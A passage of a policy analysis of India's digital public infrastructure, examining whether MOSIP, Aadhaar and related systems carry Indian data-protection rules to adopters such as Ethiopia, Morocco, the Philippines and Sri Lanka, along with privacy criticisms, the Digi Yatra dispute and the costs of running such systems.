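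Brazil adopted India's term "digital public infrastructure" but defined it for its own purposes in a June 2024 decree. The Brazilian definition covers any shared solution that serves the public interest, works across many applications and can connect physical and digital services, while Indians usually use the term for a particular set of platforms.

Under the theory of localisation, a country's law counts as evidence of Indian influence if it matches India's, and it can also count if it differs, because local officials may have reworked India's rules. The claim of influence can therefore be tested only if it requires something recognisably Indian to remain in the law.

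### What would show that a rule had travelled

The easiest check is the date, since a law that a country passed before it had any dealings with the Indian system cannot have come with it. To count as evidence that India's rules spread, a later law should also contain something distinctively Indian, because most data protection laws share many principles.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has several distinctive features that could show whether another country borrowed from it. It calls an organisation that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", where European laws use "controller". It provides for "consent managers", registered go-betweens through which people give and withdraw permission. It also places duties on the individuals it protects, who can be fined for a frivolous complaint. Unlike European law, it gives people no right against important decisions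 made by a computer alone. An adopter whose law mentions data fiduciaries has therefore probably drawn on India's act, while a right concerning automated decisions probably comes from European law.

Records of how officials wrote the text would strengthen the case, as would a comparison with similar countries that never used Indian software. The last requirement is that officials follow the rule even when it is inconvenient. For AI, the evidence would be convincing if, for example, Morocco turned down a cheap face-matching product because it failed MOSIP's liveness test, gave that as the reason, and other adopters came to expect the same of each other. No adopter has yet publicly done anything like this.

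### Four adopters

The dates already rule out a good deal.

| Country | First step with MOSIP | Identity law | General data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | After August 2018 | 2018 | 2012 |
| Morocco | August 2018 | 2020, for social registers | 2009 |
| Ethiopia | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Sri Lanka | 2022, with the Indian grant | 1968, amended 2016 | 2022 |
| India, for comparison | | 2016, for Aadhaar | 2023 |

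Only Ethiopia passed its data protection law after India did. When Morocco and the Philippines chose MOSIP, India had a statute for Aadhaar but no general privacy law for them to copy.

**The Philippines** is MOSIP's largest user, and its rules have the longest domestic history. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a president's order for a national identity system, partly because it needed an act of Congress and partly because it endangered privacy. Congress passed the Data Privacy Act in 2012, drawing on the EU's 1995 directive and on principles from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC. The identity law followed on 6 August 2018, three weeks before any country signed with MOSIP.

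The Philippine identity law resembles Aadhaar's design, down to the random twelve-digit number, the set of biometrics and the enrolment of foreign residents. Legislators almost certainly knew of Aadhaar, which had enrolled more than a billion people by then. If India influenced them, it did so by example, because they settled the design in law before the government picked a platform that suited it.

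The Philippines has drawn on sources other than India for its AI rules. The 2012 act already entitles people to know when a decision that significantly affects them will be based solely on an automated process. In December 2024 the National Privacy Commission issued guidance applying the act to AI systems that use personal data. Earlier that year ASEAN, to which the Philippines belongs, published a guide to AI governance that closely follows Singapore's framework. Singapore thus shaped the region's language on AI by offering its neighbours a usable document, without supplying their identity registers.

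**Morocco** modelled its 2009 data protection law on French and European law, and in 2019 it joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention. With some exceptions, the 2009 law bars decisions that have legal effects for a person and rest solely on automated processing of a profile. Household scores help to decide who qualifies for welfare, and a Moroccan who wants to challenge such a decision would look to this rule, which comes from French law.

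Indian influence is more plausible in the design of Morocco's population register. A 2020 law created a voluntary register that covers foreign residents as well as Moroccans and does not establish nationality, while the police still run the ordinary identity card. This is close to the idea behind Aadhaar and to MOSIP's defaults. However, Morocco already had a plan for a separate population register when the Indian software became available. The World Bank had approved a $100 million loan for identity and welfare targeting in Morocco in 2017, the year before MOSIP's launch.

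Of the four countries, Morocco has also made the clearest decision about AI. In August 2019 its data protection authority declared a moratorium on facial recognition by public bodies and companies, and extended it until the end of 2020. The authority acted under Moroccan law and because of its own concerns about surveillance. Moroccan authorities will also decide whether the face scans planned for welfare claimants are lawful.

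**Ethiopia** started with the fewest rules in place, which gave India its best chance of seeing its own rules adopted. Engineers were testing the software in 2019, parliament passed the identity law in 2023, and a general data protection law followed in 2024, after millions of people had enrolled. The 2024 law came eight months after India's, but it uses the European terms "controller" and "processor" and a European list of rights, including protection against decisions made solely by machines. A $350 million World Bank loan for the identity programme, approved a few months before the 2024 law, may have sped up its passage, although drafts had been circulating for years.

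Ethiopia's system still shows traces of India's approach. Zemichael talks about building an "Ethiopia Stack" that joins the identity system to payments, and the government's Digital Ethiopia 2030 strategy calls Fayda the country's foundational DPI. Fayda also leaves out ethnicity, which older Ethiopian identity cards commonly showed, and India's Aadhaar law forbids collecting a person's caste, religion or ethnicity. But a government trying to hold together a country with violent ethnic conflicts had its own reasons to drop ethnicity, so the parallel is suggestive at most. The omission is still a good example of what Acharya describes, because the foreign design gave officials a respectable way to do something they needed to do anyway.

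Ethiopia's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2024, a year after the identity law and separately from it. Zemichael describes the system's next steps as wallets, logins and stronger data protection. Liberia and Zambia have signed memoranda to learn from Ethiopia's experience, and any rules they adopt as a result will be Ethiopia's version.

**Sri Lanka** passed a largely European data protection act in March 2022, although it ought to show the strongest Indian influence, as India's neighbour and a country that depends on an Indian grant. Parliament passed the act days before the two governments signed the grant agreement. The drafters consulted an Indian bill among many other texts, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the laws of countries such as Singapore and Australia. The act lets people ask for a review of certain automated decisions, a right the Indian bill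 did not include. The government postponed the act's main duties, which were to begin in March 2025, and parliament amended the act later that year.

Sri Lanka's deputy minister for the digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, describes a system under close Sri Lankan control. Only the state's registration department will collect and process identity data, a government company will host it in the country, and the data protection authority is involved from the start. Chandrasekera reports in *Sri Lanka sets Q4 target for SL-UDI rollout* (2026) that the first cards with the new number will go to 16-year-olds as ordinary electronic national identity cards, so Sri Lanka is adding India's idea to a card it has issued for half a century.

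India's funding has given it more influence in Sri Lanka than anywhere else. Sri Lanka's digital ID project was due to launch by April 2026 (Bhuyan, 2025). The Atlantic Council reports that contractors then bid more than double India's grant of around $35 million, the government put the project under review, and the first digital IDs were delayed until 2027. By late September, ministers were planning a year-end pilot among government employees while negotiating with India over the shortfall, according to *Sri Lanka targets year-end digital ID pilot* (Chandrasekera, 2026).

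In November India's high commissioner put his country's support at about 25 billion rupees, according to Daily FT's *Indian High Commissioner backs SLUDI, startups and AI* (2026). If he meant Sri Lankan rupees, that is roughly $80 million, which would cover most or all of the gap. A donor giving that much could have asked for a lot in return, but the condition India is known to have set was that the main contractor be Indian. This suggests that India sees these projects more as a way to win business and goodwill than to spread rules.

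Sri Lanka had a draft national AI strategy by 2024, and the first Indian contribution to its AI is a product. Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, is working with Sri Lankan organisations on models for Sinhala, the majority language. The high commissioner welcomed the work, which is at an early stage. If government offices came to rely on such a model, Sarvam's choices about training data and safety tuning would affect Sri Lankans directly, unlike MOSIP's defaults.

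All these documents concern how governments and companies use AI or handle personal data, and none is designed to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

### Bangladesh and India's other neighbours

Some writers on digital rights in South Asia extend the Delhi effect to legislation, arguing that India's 2021 rules for internet intermediaries and its 2023 data protection act have set precedents for neighbouring countries.

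Bangladesh copied text from India's 2021 social media rules into a draft regulation but never adopted it. India's rules require large social media companies to appoint a compliance officer and a complaints officer who live in the country. Large messaging services must also be able to identify the first sender of a message, which is hard to do without weakening encryption. In February 2022, Bangladesh's telecoms regulator published a draft with the same requirements. The tracing requirement is unusual and India's rules came first, so the match is good evidence of copying. The draft was still not in force when Sheikh Hasina's government fell in August 2024.

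The claim about the data protection act is much weaker. Bangladesh was already circulating drafts of its own law in 2022, a year before India passed its act. Those drafts required companies to store certain kinds of data inside the country. India had proposed something similar in bills of 2018 and 2019 and then dropped it as a general rule. Bangladesh may have borrowed the idea from those bills, but it could equally have taken it from China, Russia or Vietnam. Sri Lanka's government modelled its Online Safety Act of 2024 on Singapore's law on online falsehoods, not on an Indian law.

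Bangladesh is also a poor test of whether infrastructure spreads influence, because it uses so little of India's. It began its own biometric identity register in 2008, before Aadhaar issued its first number. In November 2022 it launched Binimoy, a payment platform inspired by UPI, which cost about $6 million. Joining was voluntary, and the dominant mobile-money companies stayed out. In 2025 the central bank suspended the platform, citing irregularities and breach of contract. The bank is now building a replacement on Mojaloop, another open-source system, partly to depend less on foreign proprietary technology.

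The clearest copying of Indian rules happened in Bangladesh, where the Indian model of infrastructure failed, while the countries that adopted the software based their laws on other sources. Bangladesh and India share a legal inheritance from British rule, and their officials can read each other's statutes in English. Those links probably explain the borrowing better than the software does.

### Whose norms travel?

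Even where an adopter follows MOSIP's approach, it is hard to call that approach India's. The initial funding of about $28 million came from the Gates Foundation and Omidyar Network in the United States, Norway's aid agency, and the Indian charities Tata Trusts and Pratiksha Trust. Fingerprint formats follow international standards, and the login and wallet components use protocols from global internet bodies. The laboratory that tests devices is Australian, and a British one is seeking accreditation. One of the few standards MOSIP wrote itself is a format for putting personal details and biometrics into a signed QR code.

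India's own ideas on privacy also come partly from abroad. According to Xavier, its civil servants turned to Washington and Brussels for a digital privacy model after 2017. A country that copied Indian law would therefore be adopting some European ideas indirectly.

In 2017 the World Bank, which lends money for these systems, and partners including the Gates Foundation and Omidyar Network published ten principles on identification, which they revised in 2021. The principles call for coverage of everyone without discrimination, open standards, independence from any single vendor, privacy by design, a legal framework that protects people's data, and independent oversight with a way to settle complaints. Most features that might look Indian in Ethiopia or Morocco, such as a number for all residents and vendor independence, appear on that list. India's ideas and these principles developed together,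 with some of the same funders, so a country's adoption of one isn't evidence against the influence of the other.

A government can install MOSIP without a data protection act, and the university that hosts the project cannot require one. The World Bank recommends such an act in its principles and can make a loan depend on particular steps. Its loan for Ethiopia's programme is about ten times India's original grant to Sri Lanka. By 2023, more than fifty countries had asked the Bank for help with digital infrastructure, so its staff have a say in far more systems than India's diplomats do.

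The UN's influence is easier to see in the software itself, which has moved away from India's example on birth registration and towards the UN's. One of the UN's development goals is legal identity for all by 2030, "including birth registration". UN agencies therefore want a person's identity to begin with the civil register, where the state records births, marriages and deaths. Aadhaar instead enrolled people of any age, many of whom had no birth certificate. MOSIP now connects to OpenCRVS, an open-source civil registration system, so a registrar who records a birth can create the child's identity at the same time. Tonga already links the two, and Uganda has moved birth and death registration into its identity authority. In Sri Lanka, the UN Development Programme and other partners are involved in plans for digital infrastructure that include a new civil register (Chandrasekera, 2026, *Sri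 Lanka advances DPI plans with UNDP, development partners*).

Nepal, the next case to watch, must choose among a system such as MOSIP, a Chinese vendor's package and open-source software of its own. A $50 million World Bank credit and a $40 million Asian Development Bank loan fund the project, and the Atlantic Council suggests watching whether the lenders demand open standards that would let Nepal switch systems later. If they do and Nepal picks MOSIP, it will use Indian software under an openness rule set by its lenders.

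## What privacy problems come with the Indian model?

Critics of the Indian model mainly complain that a shared identity number makes it easy to link a person's records, that governments keep adding uses for the number after people have enrolled, and that some of the companies running the systems do not have to answer the public's questions. Indian law does little about these problems so far. Most of the country's 2023 data protection act takes effect only in May 2027, and the board that will enforce it has no members. Countries that adopt the software could protect privacy better under their own laws. Courts in Jamaica and Kenya have already used Indian judges' arguments to restrain identity schemes in their countries.

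### Joining up a person's records

UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, learns fairly little about how people use their numbers. When a ration shop checks a customer's fingerprint, UIDAI logs which organisation asked but doesn't learn what the customer was collecting. The greater risk comes from other organisations storing the number. If a welfare office, a bank and a hospital all keep a person's twelve-digit Aadhaar number beside their name, anyone who obtains the three databases can use it to match the records. Without the number, they would have to compare names and addresses, which is slower and produces more mistakes.

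Payment records make the joined file far more revealing. Indians use UPI for very small purchases, and CSIS points out that such a history can indicate facts nobody asked about. Regular gifts to a religious body suggest a person's faith, purchases from clinics suggest an illness, and transfers between friends map a social circle. The Aadhaar law forbids UIDAI from recording anyone's religion, but a year of payments may reveal it anyway. CSIS is warning about what the data makes possible, and gives no example of officials using UPI records this way.

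Defenders of the model reply that India keeps the systems separate. No single database holds identity, payments and documents, and the account aggregators that carry bank records cannot read them. The central bank also requires companies to store Indian payment data in India, which keeps it away from foreign governments and firms. But this separation offers little protection against the Indian state, which can order its own agencies to share data. Section 17 of the data protection act (India Code, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023)) lets the central government exempt any state agency from the act entirely on grounds such as security or public order. The government's own use of data it receives from that agency is then exempt too.

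### New uses after enrolment

*Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (Raghunath, 2026) traces Aadhaar to a 2006 plan for a digital identity for families below the poverty line. UIDAI then extended the scheme to all residents, and later governments built a health account and a portable ration card on top of it. By 2017 the government had also told people to link Aadhaar to their bank accounts, phone numbers and tax records. Someone who enrolled in 2011 to claim subsidised grain could not have known that her phone company would ask for her Aadhaar number six years later.

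Supporters can fairly say that infrastructure is meant to be reused. The portable ration card lets migrant workers collect grain far from home, and few would have objected to this use if asked at enrolment. The usual safeguard is to ask for consent to each new use, but consent means little when refusing it leaves a claimant without food.

The 2023 act goes further and makes consent unnecessary for many new uses. Once a person has agreed to let the state use her data for one benefit, the state may use it for any other benefit that the rules list. It may also use data from any official register that the central government has approved for the purpose, even if she never agreed. The act gives the example of a pregnant woman who signs up for maternity benefits, after which the government checks whether she qualifies for other help. She may well be glad of the money, but officials could use the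 same check to decide that she is too well off for something she already receives.

### Operators outside the Right to Information Act

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 lets any citizen demand documents from a public authority, such as UIDAI. NPCI, the company that runs UPI, says it is not a public authority, and Rajkotwala and Jadhav treat it as outside the act because it is not an arm of the state. Reddy and Byadwal (2026), in *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?*, argue that NPCI meets the legal definition and is evading it. The definition covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances, so the dispute depends on whether a court would find that it covers NPCI, which the central bank helped to create and whose shareholders include many state-owned banks.

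NPCI's customers cannot take their business elsewhere. In 2016 a committee appointed by the finance ministry reported that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's shares. It recommended wider ownership and a separation between running the network and regulating it, but its advice was not binding. In 2019 the central bank tried to license competitors. That attempt failed, according to an article published by CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, and NPCI remains the only company with a licence of its kind.

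The best defence of NPCI is that the Reserve Bank of India supervises it and can order it to change its rules, although a bank supervisor mainly looks after the safety of the payment system. A company can also move faster than a ministry, and UPI's growth suggests that this mattered. But if NPCI is right about the law, citizens have no right to ask it what data it gives the police. IT for Change's *Recovering the 'public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025) blames this kind of weakness on an overall strategy that it says neglects citizens' well-being, and calls for transparency and public participation in how the government designs such systems.

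The problem is worse because no statute defines DPI, so a system has no extra legal duties for being DPI, however many people depend on it. Ministers can use the term in speeches and procurement documents, and companies can seek the label for its prestige, without taking on any obligation.

### A data protection act still mostly out of force

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government waited more than two years to start bringing it into force, and it is doing so in stages.

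| In force from | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the creation of the Data Protection Board, powers to make rules, a change to the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent, individual rights, duties of organisations, complaints, penalties |

The Data Protection Board of India still has no chair or members. The IT ministry invited applications for the posts on 6 May 2026, but an official said the appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). In the meantime, a High Court told a petitioner to take his case to the Board, although it had no members to hear it, as LiveLaw's *Compliance Without Court* reports.

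The same problem affects consent managers, the licensed go-betweens that are the act's most original idea. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, explains that an Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual, whereas a European consent tool works for the website that hires it. Companies have been able to apply for registration online since November, but the applications go to the empty Board, and people will not be able to use a consent manager under the act until May 2027.

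When the main duties begin, the strictest will apply to few organisations. An ordinary "data fiduciary" must give notice, keep data secure and report breaches. Only a "significant data fiduciary", which the central government has to name, must also appoint an independent auditor and carry out data protection impact assessments, which set out what it does with people's data and how it will manage the risks to their rights. The government is to consider the volume and sensitivity of the data when it chooses these organisations, so UPI and Digi Yatra would be natural candidates, but it doesn't have to name either.

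In May 2027, the act will also repeal an older provision that let people claim compensation when a company failed to protect sensitive data. The Board will be able to fine an organisation, with the money going to the state, but apparently not to award compensation, according to Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025).

Since November 2025, Indian officials have been able to withhold any personal information requested under the Right to Information Act. Previously, they could do so only if the information had no link to public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without justification. Article 14's *The Data Protection Act Is Critical for Privacy* argues that the state increasingly cites privacy to refuse information about its own work while collecting more data on citizens. The government responds that another clause still lets officials release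 a document when the public interest outweighs the harm. But that clause leaves the judgement to officials, and the protection that people were meant to get in return for this change has not started. Challenges to the data protection act and its rules are pending in the Supreme Court, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva.

### Digi Yatra

Digi Yatra illustrates the limits on what outsiders can learn about such a system. It lets passengers at Indian airports scan their faces instead of showing papers at the terminal entrance, security and boarding gate. The not-for-profit Digi Yatra Foundation runs it. The aviation minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that the state's Airports Authority owns 26 per cent of the foundation and five airport companies own the rest. Another minister had told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that February that the Right to Information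 Act doesn't cover the foundation.

Under Digi Yatra's stated design, a traveller's data stays mostly on her phone. According to the Digi Yatra Foundation's *Digi Yatra Privacy Policy*, the app compares a selfie with her Aadhaar photograph, deletes that photograph and stores a signed credential containing the selfie on the phone. Under the policy, she sends the credential to the departure airport before each trip, and the airport may keep it for up to 24 hours after the flight leaves. Ministers have repeatedly told parliament that there is no central store of passengers' data.

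In 2024, technical reporting cited by Rajkotwala and Jadhav alleged that the original app was also sending data to Amazon cloud servers linked to Data Evolve, the private company that had built the system. The foundation replied in Rediff's *Digi Yatra User Data Safe* that neither it nor any service provider could see users' data, and that its blockchain held only codes for checking whether the data was intact. It also told The Hindu that the app had always been under its full control, and that Data Evolve, which had managed the service on its behalf, no longer had any connection with it.

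Court records make that reassurance harder to accept. Bar & Bench's *Who owns Digi Yatra?* reports that the foundation chose Data Evolve through a start-up competition in 2021 and began to end the relationship in January 2024, after allegations that the company's promoter had been involved in diverting about 365 million rupees in traffic fines. In March 2024 the foundation asked the Delhi High Court to urgently protect passenger data. Before hearing from the company, the judge barred it from using or copying the data and ordered it to hand over source code, Amazon credentials and access to the app stores. She also sent two court officials to its Hyderabad offices to collect them.

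The foundation sought a court order to stop its vendor from copying passenger data weeks before it told the public that no vendor could see that data. The request may have been a precaution, and an injunction doesn't prove that data leaked. But the list of items the vendor was to hand over suggests that it held the credentials needed to run the platform, which is hard to reconcile with the foundation having had full control all along.

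Data Evolve and the foundation are still arguing about who owns the software. The Delhi court set out the questions for trial in October 2025, starting with whether the foundation is the rightful owner. Data Evolve has sued separately in Telangana, where it is based. According to Bar & Bench's *Telangana High Court asks trial court to decide Digi Yatra IP injunction*, the company says consultants copied its app without permission and the foundation put the copy into 28 airports, although their agreement covered four. No court has ruled on the claim.

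The public learned about all this from journalists and a commercial dispute. No law required the foundation to show before the launch that the system worked as its sponsors described, and none does now. Patel (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Kerala High Court asked whether Digi Yatra was processing travellers' biometrics without a working Data Protection Board to oversee it. Digi Yatra's chief executive wants "DPI status" for Digi Yatra so that it can expand to hotels, offices and examination halls.

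MOSIP's open licence lets a country avoid the dispute over ownership, but the country could still face the same dispute over passwords and access if its contract with an integrator ended badly.

### The Supreme Court's Aadhaar judgment

Opponents first took Aadhaar to the Supreme Court in 2012. In August 2017, during that litigation, nine judges held unanimously that India's constitution protects privacy. In September 2018, five judges applied that ruling to Aadhaar and upheld most of the scheme by four votes to one.

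The court used a test of proportionality. The state may restrict privacy only through a law with a legitimate aim, by means that serve the aim and go no further than necessary, and only if the benefit justifies the intrusion. The majority thought Aadhaar passed because, in their view, UIDAI collected little data, did not learn the purpose of each check and could not build a profile of anyone. They also gave weight to the dignity poor people gain from actually receiving their benefits. The government could therefore go on requiring Aadhaar for welfare paid from central funds and for income tax.

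The majority also stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar under the law as it stood, and struck down the orders requiring people to link it to bank accounts and phone numbers. Schools could not require it for admission. The judges cut the time UIDAI could keep its logs of identity checks from five years to six months, and removed a clause that let a fairly senior official authorise disclosure on national security grounds.

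Some of those limits proved temporary. In 2019 parliament amended the law so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar for customers who volunteered it. In January 2025 the IT ministry issued rules letting other private organisations apply to use Aadhaar checks for purposes that include improving services. Nobody has to agree to such a check, but a hotel or an employer can make refusal inconvenient by offering a slow alternative.

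Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the dissenter, would have struck down the entire law. The government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure for tax and spending that denies the upper house a vote, and he called this "a fraud on the Constitution". He also thought the scheme failed the proportionality test because UIDAI both ran and policed the system without independent oversight, and because a single number across many databases would let the state or a company profile a person. He added that failed fingerprint checks could leave people without food. He and the majority largely agreed about what privacy requires, but differed mainly on whether to trust the design and UIDAI's assurances about it. The Digi Yatra dispute gives some reason to side with Chandrachud.

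### Jamaica and Kenya

In April 2019, three Jamaican judges struck down the whole of a 2017 law that made it an offence not to enrol in a national biometric register. Julian Robinson, an opposition politician, had challenged it. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes examined the Aadhaar opinions in detail and found Chandrachud's dissent more alert to privacy and freedom than the majority opinion. He shared Chandrachud's concern about what officials could learn by combining records under one number. Jamaica passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

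The Kenyan court's ruling was closer to that of the Indian majority. The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies challenged a national register called Huduma Namba. The Forum represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers. An Indian security researcher who had studied Aadhaar gave evidence for the challengers. In January 2020 three High Court judges, citing the Indian rulings, barred the government from collecting DNA and GPS coordinates. They allowed the rest to continue if the government first put a comprehensive legal framework in place.

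In October 2021 another Kenyan judge ruled the roll-out of the cards unlawful because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. The ruling was based on Kenya's 2019 data protection act, whose rule on assessments follows European law. Indian law would require such an assessment for a national identity scheme only if the government chose to impose the duty. In December 2023 a judge paused the Kenyan scheme's successor, Maisha Namba, on similar grounds, and it resumed the following February.

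These cases are the clearest examples so far of an Indian idea shaping rules abroad, but India's exports played no part in them. Neither Jamaica's register nor Kenya's ran on MOSIP. The arguments spread through the legal inheritance and language that also link India with Bangladesh, and through witnesses whom campaigners shared. The Indian government was not promoting these ideas either, and the reasoning Jamaica adopted came from a judge who wanted to strike down India's flagship system.

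### Safeguards on offer

MOSIP addresses the privacy complaints partly through technical features. People can give out a temporary, replaceable number instead of their permanent one. The system can also give each bank or ministry a different token for the same person, so that two organisations cannot match their records by comparing tokens. People can lock their fingerprints to prevent their use in identity checks. UIDAI added similar features to Aadhaar in 2018, after years of criticism and after hundreds of millions of people had already given out their permanent numbers. A country building a new ID system with MOSIP can include them from the start.

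These features protect best against the linking of records, but a government can still switch them off or order two ministries to match their files by name and date of birth. Tokens also don't prevent new uses that the law permits, or help when an operator refuses to answer questions.

The United Nations has tried to fill that gap with its Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, launched alongside the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The UN's technology envoy and its development programme led the work. According to the South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, the framework covers the governance, design, deployment and use of DPI, and lists risks and safeguards for each stage of a system's life. A ministry could use it as a checklist before signing a contract, when changes are cheap. But the framework is only guidance, and governments face no penalty for ignoring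 it. It would have more effect if lenders required borrowers to follow it.

The other common defence is that the alternatives are worse. RIS's *DPI Handbook*, from a Delhi think tank with ties to the foreign ministry, points to the power of big American technology companies and the surveillance built into China's systems, and presents India's approach as a distinct hybrid. The argument is strong for MOSIP, whose open code freed Uganda from its previous supplier's "black box", but weaker for India's domestic systems. SFLC.in's *DPI*, by an Indian digital rights group, says these remain largely closed-source at every layer. Public ownership hasn't kept out big American companies either. Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe handle most UPI payments.

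### AI and the data

AI makes linked records more useful, but it also makes mistakes in them more damaging. The southern state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to find families too well off for subsidised food. It matches people across government databases by comparing details such as names and addresses. In 2024 Al Jazeera reported that a rickshaw puller's family had lost its food ration because the software confused him with a car owner of a similar name. A shared number would have prevented that mistake, which is an argument for linking files by Aadhaar, but it would also make it easier for an automated system to access every file on a person.

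Payments raise the same difficulty. Since April 2026 Indian payment platforms have been able to vary their security checks according to the estimated risk of each transaction. The change also moved more responsibility for fraud from customers to banks and payment companies, which is good for customers but gives these firms a reason to block unusual transactions. A model trained on past payments could learn to treat members of one religion as riskier even if the data did not record religion. The 2023 act will require organisations to keep data accurate and complete if they use it to make decisions about people, but accurate data would not prevent this.

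The act is permissive about training AI models on personal data. It exempts research and statistics as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific person. A welfare department might argue that this exemption covers training a fraud model on a million farmers' records, even if it later uses the model to assess other farmers. The courts have not yet settled whether that argument holds. The act also exempts the state from the duty to erase data it no longer needs, so old records can still be used to train new models.

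For developers of frontier models, the most important exemption covers personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. A company that collects text from the web can therefore train on an Indian's public blog without her consent. The exemption does not cover what a friend posts about her, and a company gathering billions of pages can hardly separate the two, so the Board might still be able to act against it. European law has no such general exemption. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator was able to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for training on it, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about a month.

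## Can governments with weak administrations run and supervise these systems?

Governments with weak administrations can run these systems if someone else pays for much of the work, but they have had more trouble supervising them. The software is free, but registering a large population, hiring engineers and managing suppliers can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Two experiments in India found that similar fingerprint checks helped welfare claimants in one state and caused some in another to lose their food. Elsewhere, many of the regulators who would have to notice that kind of harm lack money and staff, especially staff who understand AI.

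### What free software leaves to pay for

Zemichael, who directs Ethiopia's identity programme, tells other governments that open-source software is "free to license" but not "free to run". He told Biometric Update that a country that downloads MOSIP still needs its own technical team to install, secure and update it. His engineers have had to run the system while connecting it to banks and ministries, and he says a dedicated integrator would have let them concentrate on running it.

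The World Bank is financing Ethiopia's digital ID system with a $300 million credit and a $50 million grant over about five years, ending in January 2029. The budget in its project plan, *Ethiopia Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project*, is a good guide to what such a system costs.

| Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|
| Registering people and issuing IDs | 214 |
| Software | 44 |
| Connecting services and building a wider "digital stack" | 35 |
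| Servers and data centres | 18 |
| Public communication and consultation | 14 |
| Project management | 12 |
| Digital security | 6 |
| Setting up the identity agency | 4 |
| Setting up a data protection commission | 3 |
| Total | 350 |

Registration takes three-fifths of the money. The plan was to pay outside agents between $0.60 and $3.80 for each person they register, depending on the location, and to lend them the equipment. Even the $44 million for software has to cover things that don't come free with MOSIP, such as licences for the program that searches for duplicate fingerprints. Legal work also takes time. The Bank's staff had advised Ethiopia on identity since 2016 and contributed to its 2023 identity law.

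MOSIP, by comparison, costs an estimated $5 million to $7 million a year to run for all its partner countries together. The Ethiopian project comes to about $70 million a year for one country, at least ten times as much.

Ethiopia has had trouble spending the World Bank's money for its digital ID programme. By the end of March 2026, more than two years after approving the project, the Bank had paid out $60.5 million, according to its *Ethiopia Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project Implementation Support Review* (2026). Three-quarters of that was paid in the previous nine months. The programme had no contract manager, although the Bank had raised the matter before, and the Bank wanted the finance ministry to relax its salary rules so that the programme could hire one. A server supplier had signed its contract and then failed for two months to provide the required financial guarantee.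 The programme counted 29 signed contracts worth $36.5 million, while the Bank's tracking system showed 31 worth $14.1 million. A $54 million contract for agents to register people, particularly in rural areas, was still awaiting clearance.

The Bank still rated the project's progress satisfactory, with some reason. More than 39 million people had registered, mainly through the state telecoms company, the post office and banks, and the programme's help desks were resolving over 30,000 complaints and queries a day. But the review projected 90 million registrations by September, and Ethiopia had reached only nearly 50 million in August. The software was working, but the programme was short of people who could buy equipment, manage suppliers and reach the countryside.

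### Dependence on donors

Foundations pay for most of the work on MOSIP in Bangalore, while development lenders and governments pay for the national systems that use it. In Nigeria, for example, the lenders are the World Bank, the European Investment Bank and the French development agency.

The Gates Foundation has two current grants to MOSIP's host university, worth more than $28 million in total and running to 2028 and 2029. Biometric Update reports that the foundation has signalled it will scale back parts of its funding for financial inclusion worldwide by 2030. It is not yet clear whether the cuts will include MOSIP, but MOSIP's president, S. Rajagopalan, is already planning for less charitable funding. He wants universities in adopting countries and about a hundred commercial partners to take over some of the development.

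If the grants ended, the registers would keep working because each country runs its own copy, but keeping them updated would be harder. In May 2026, Ethiopia was still on an old version of MOSIP and was planning to move to the supported one. Sanjith Sundaram, who manages MOSIP's partners, says the project couldn't rely on volunteers to write its code at the start because governments needed it too urgently. Companies could do the work, but they would put paying customers first, which would disadvantage the poorest adopters.

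India's government could easily afford to replace the Gates Foundation's funding for MOSIP. Doing so would give it more say over the project than it has ever had, but would also make the software less attractive to governments that chose it to avoid depending on anyone.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence on how biometric systems affect a weak administration comes from India, where three economists worked with two state governments that introduced fingerprint checks in random order. The first study, *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016), examined smartcards in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The cards were used for two welfare programmes: a job scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year, and pensions for poor people who cannot work. They were separate from Aadhaar but served the same purpose.

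Under the old system, wages passed through the same local officials who reported how much work people had done, so an official could claim wages for work nobody did and keep the money. Under the new system, banks hired local people to check each recipient's fingerprint and hand over the cash in the village.

A lottery decided which subdistricts got the cards first and which waited two years. The study covered 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. The researchers carried out nearly 16,000 household surveys and compared the answers with official payment records to measure leakage, the money that left the government but never reached its intended recipients.

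Workers in the subdistricts that went first received their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their households earned 24 per cent more from the scheme, although the government spent no more on it. Leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31 per cent. In the pension programme it fell by nearly half, from 6 per cent. The share of households that got work under the scheme rose from 42 to 49 per cent. Officials could no longer bill so easily for workers who did not exist, and the researchers think they responded by providing more real work.

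These averages include villages that never received the cards. After two years only about half of all payments used the new system, so the results show the effect of adopting the reform and carrying it out imperfectly. Even so, the new system cost the job scheme $4 million and cut leakage by about $38.5 million a year. About nine in ten people who had used it preferred it to the old one.

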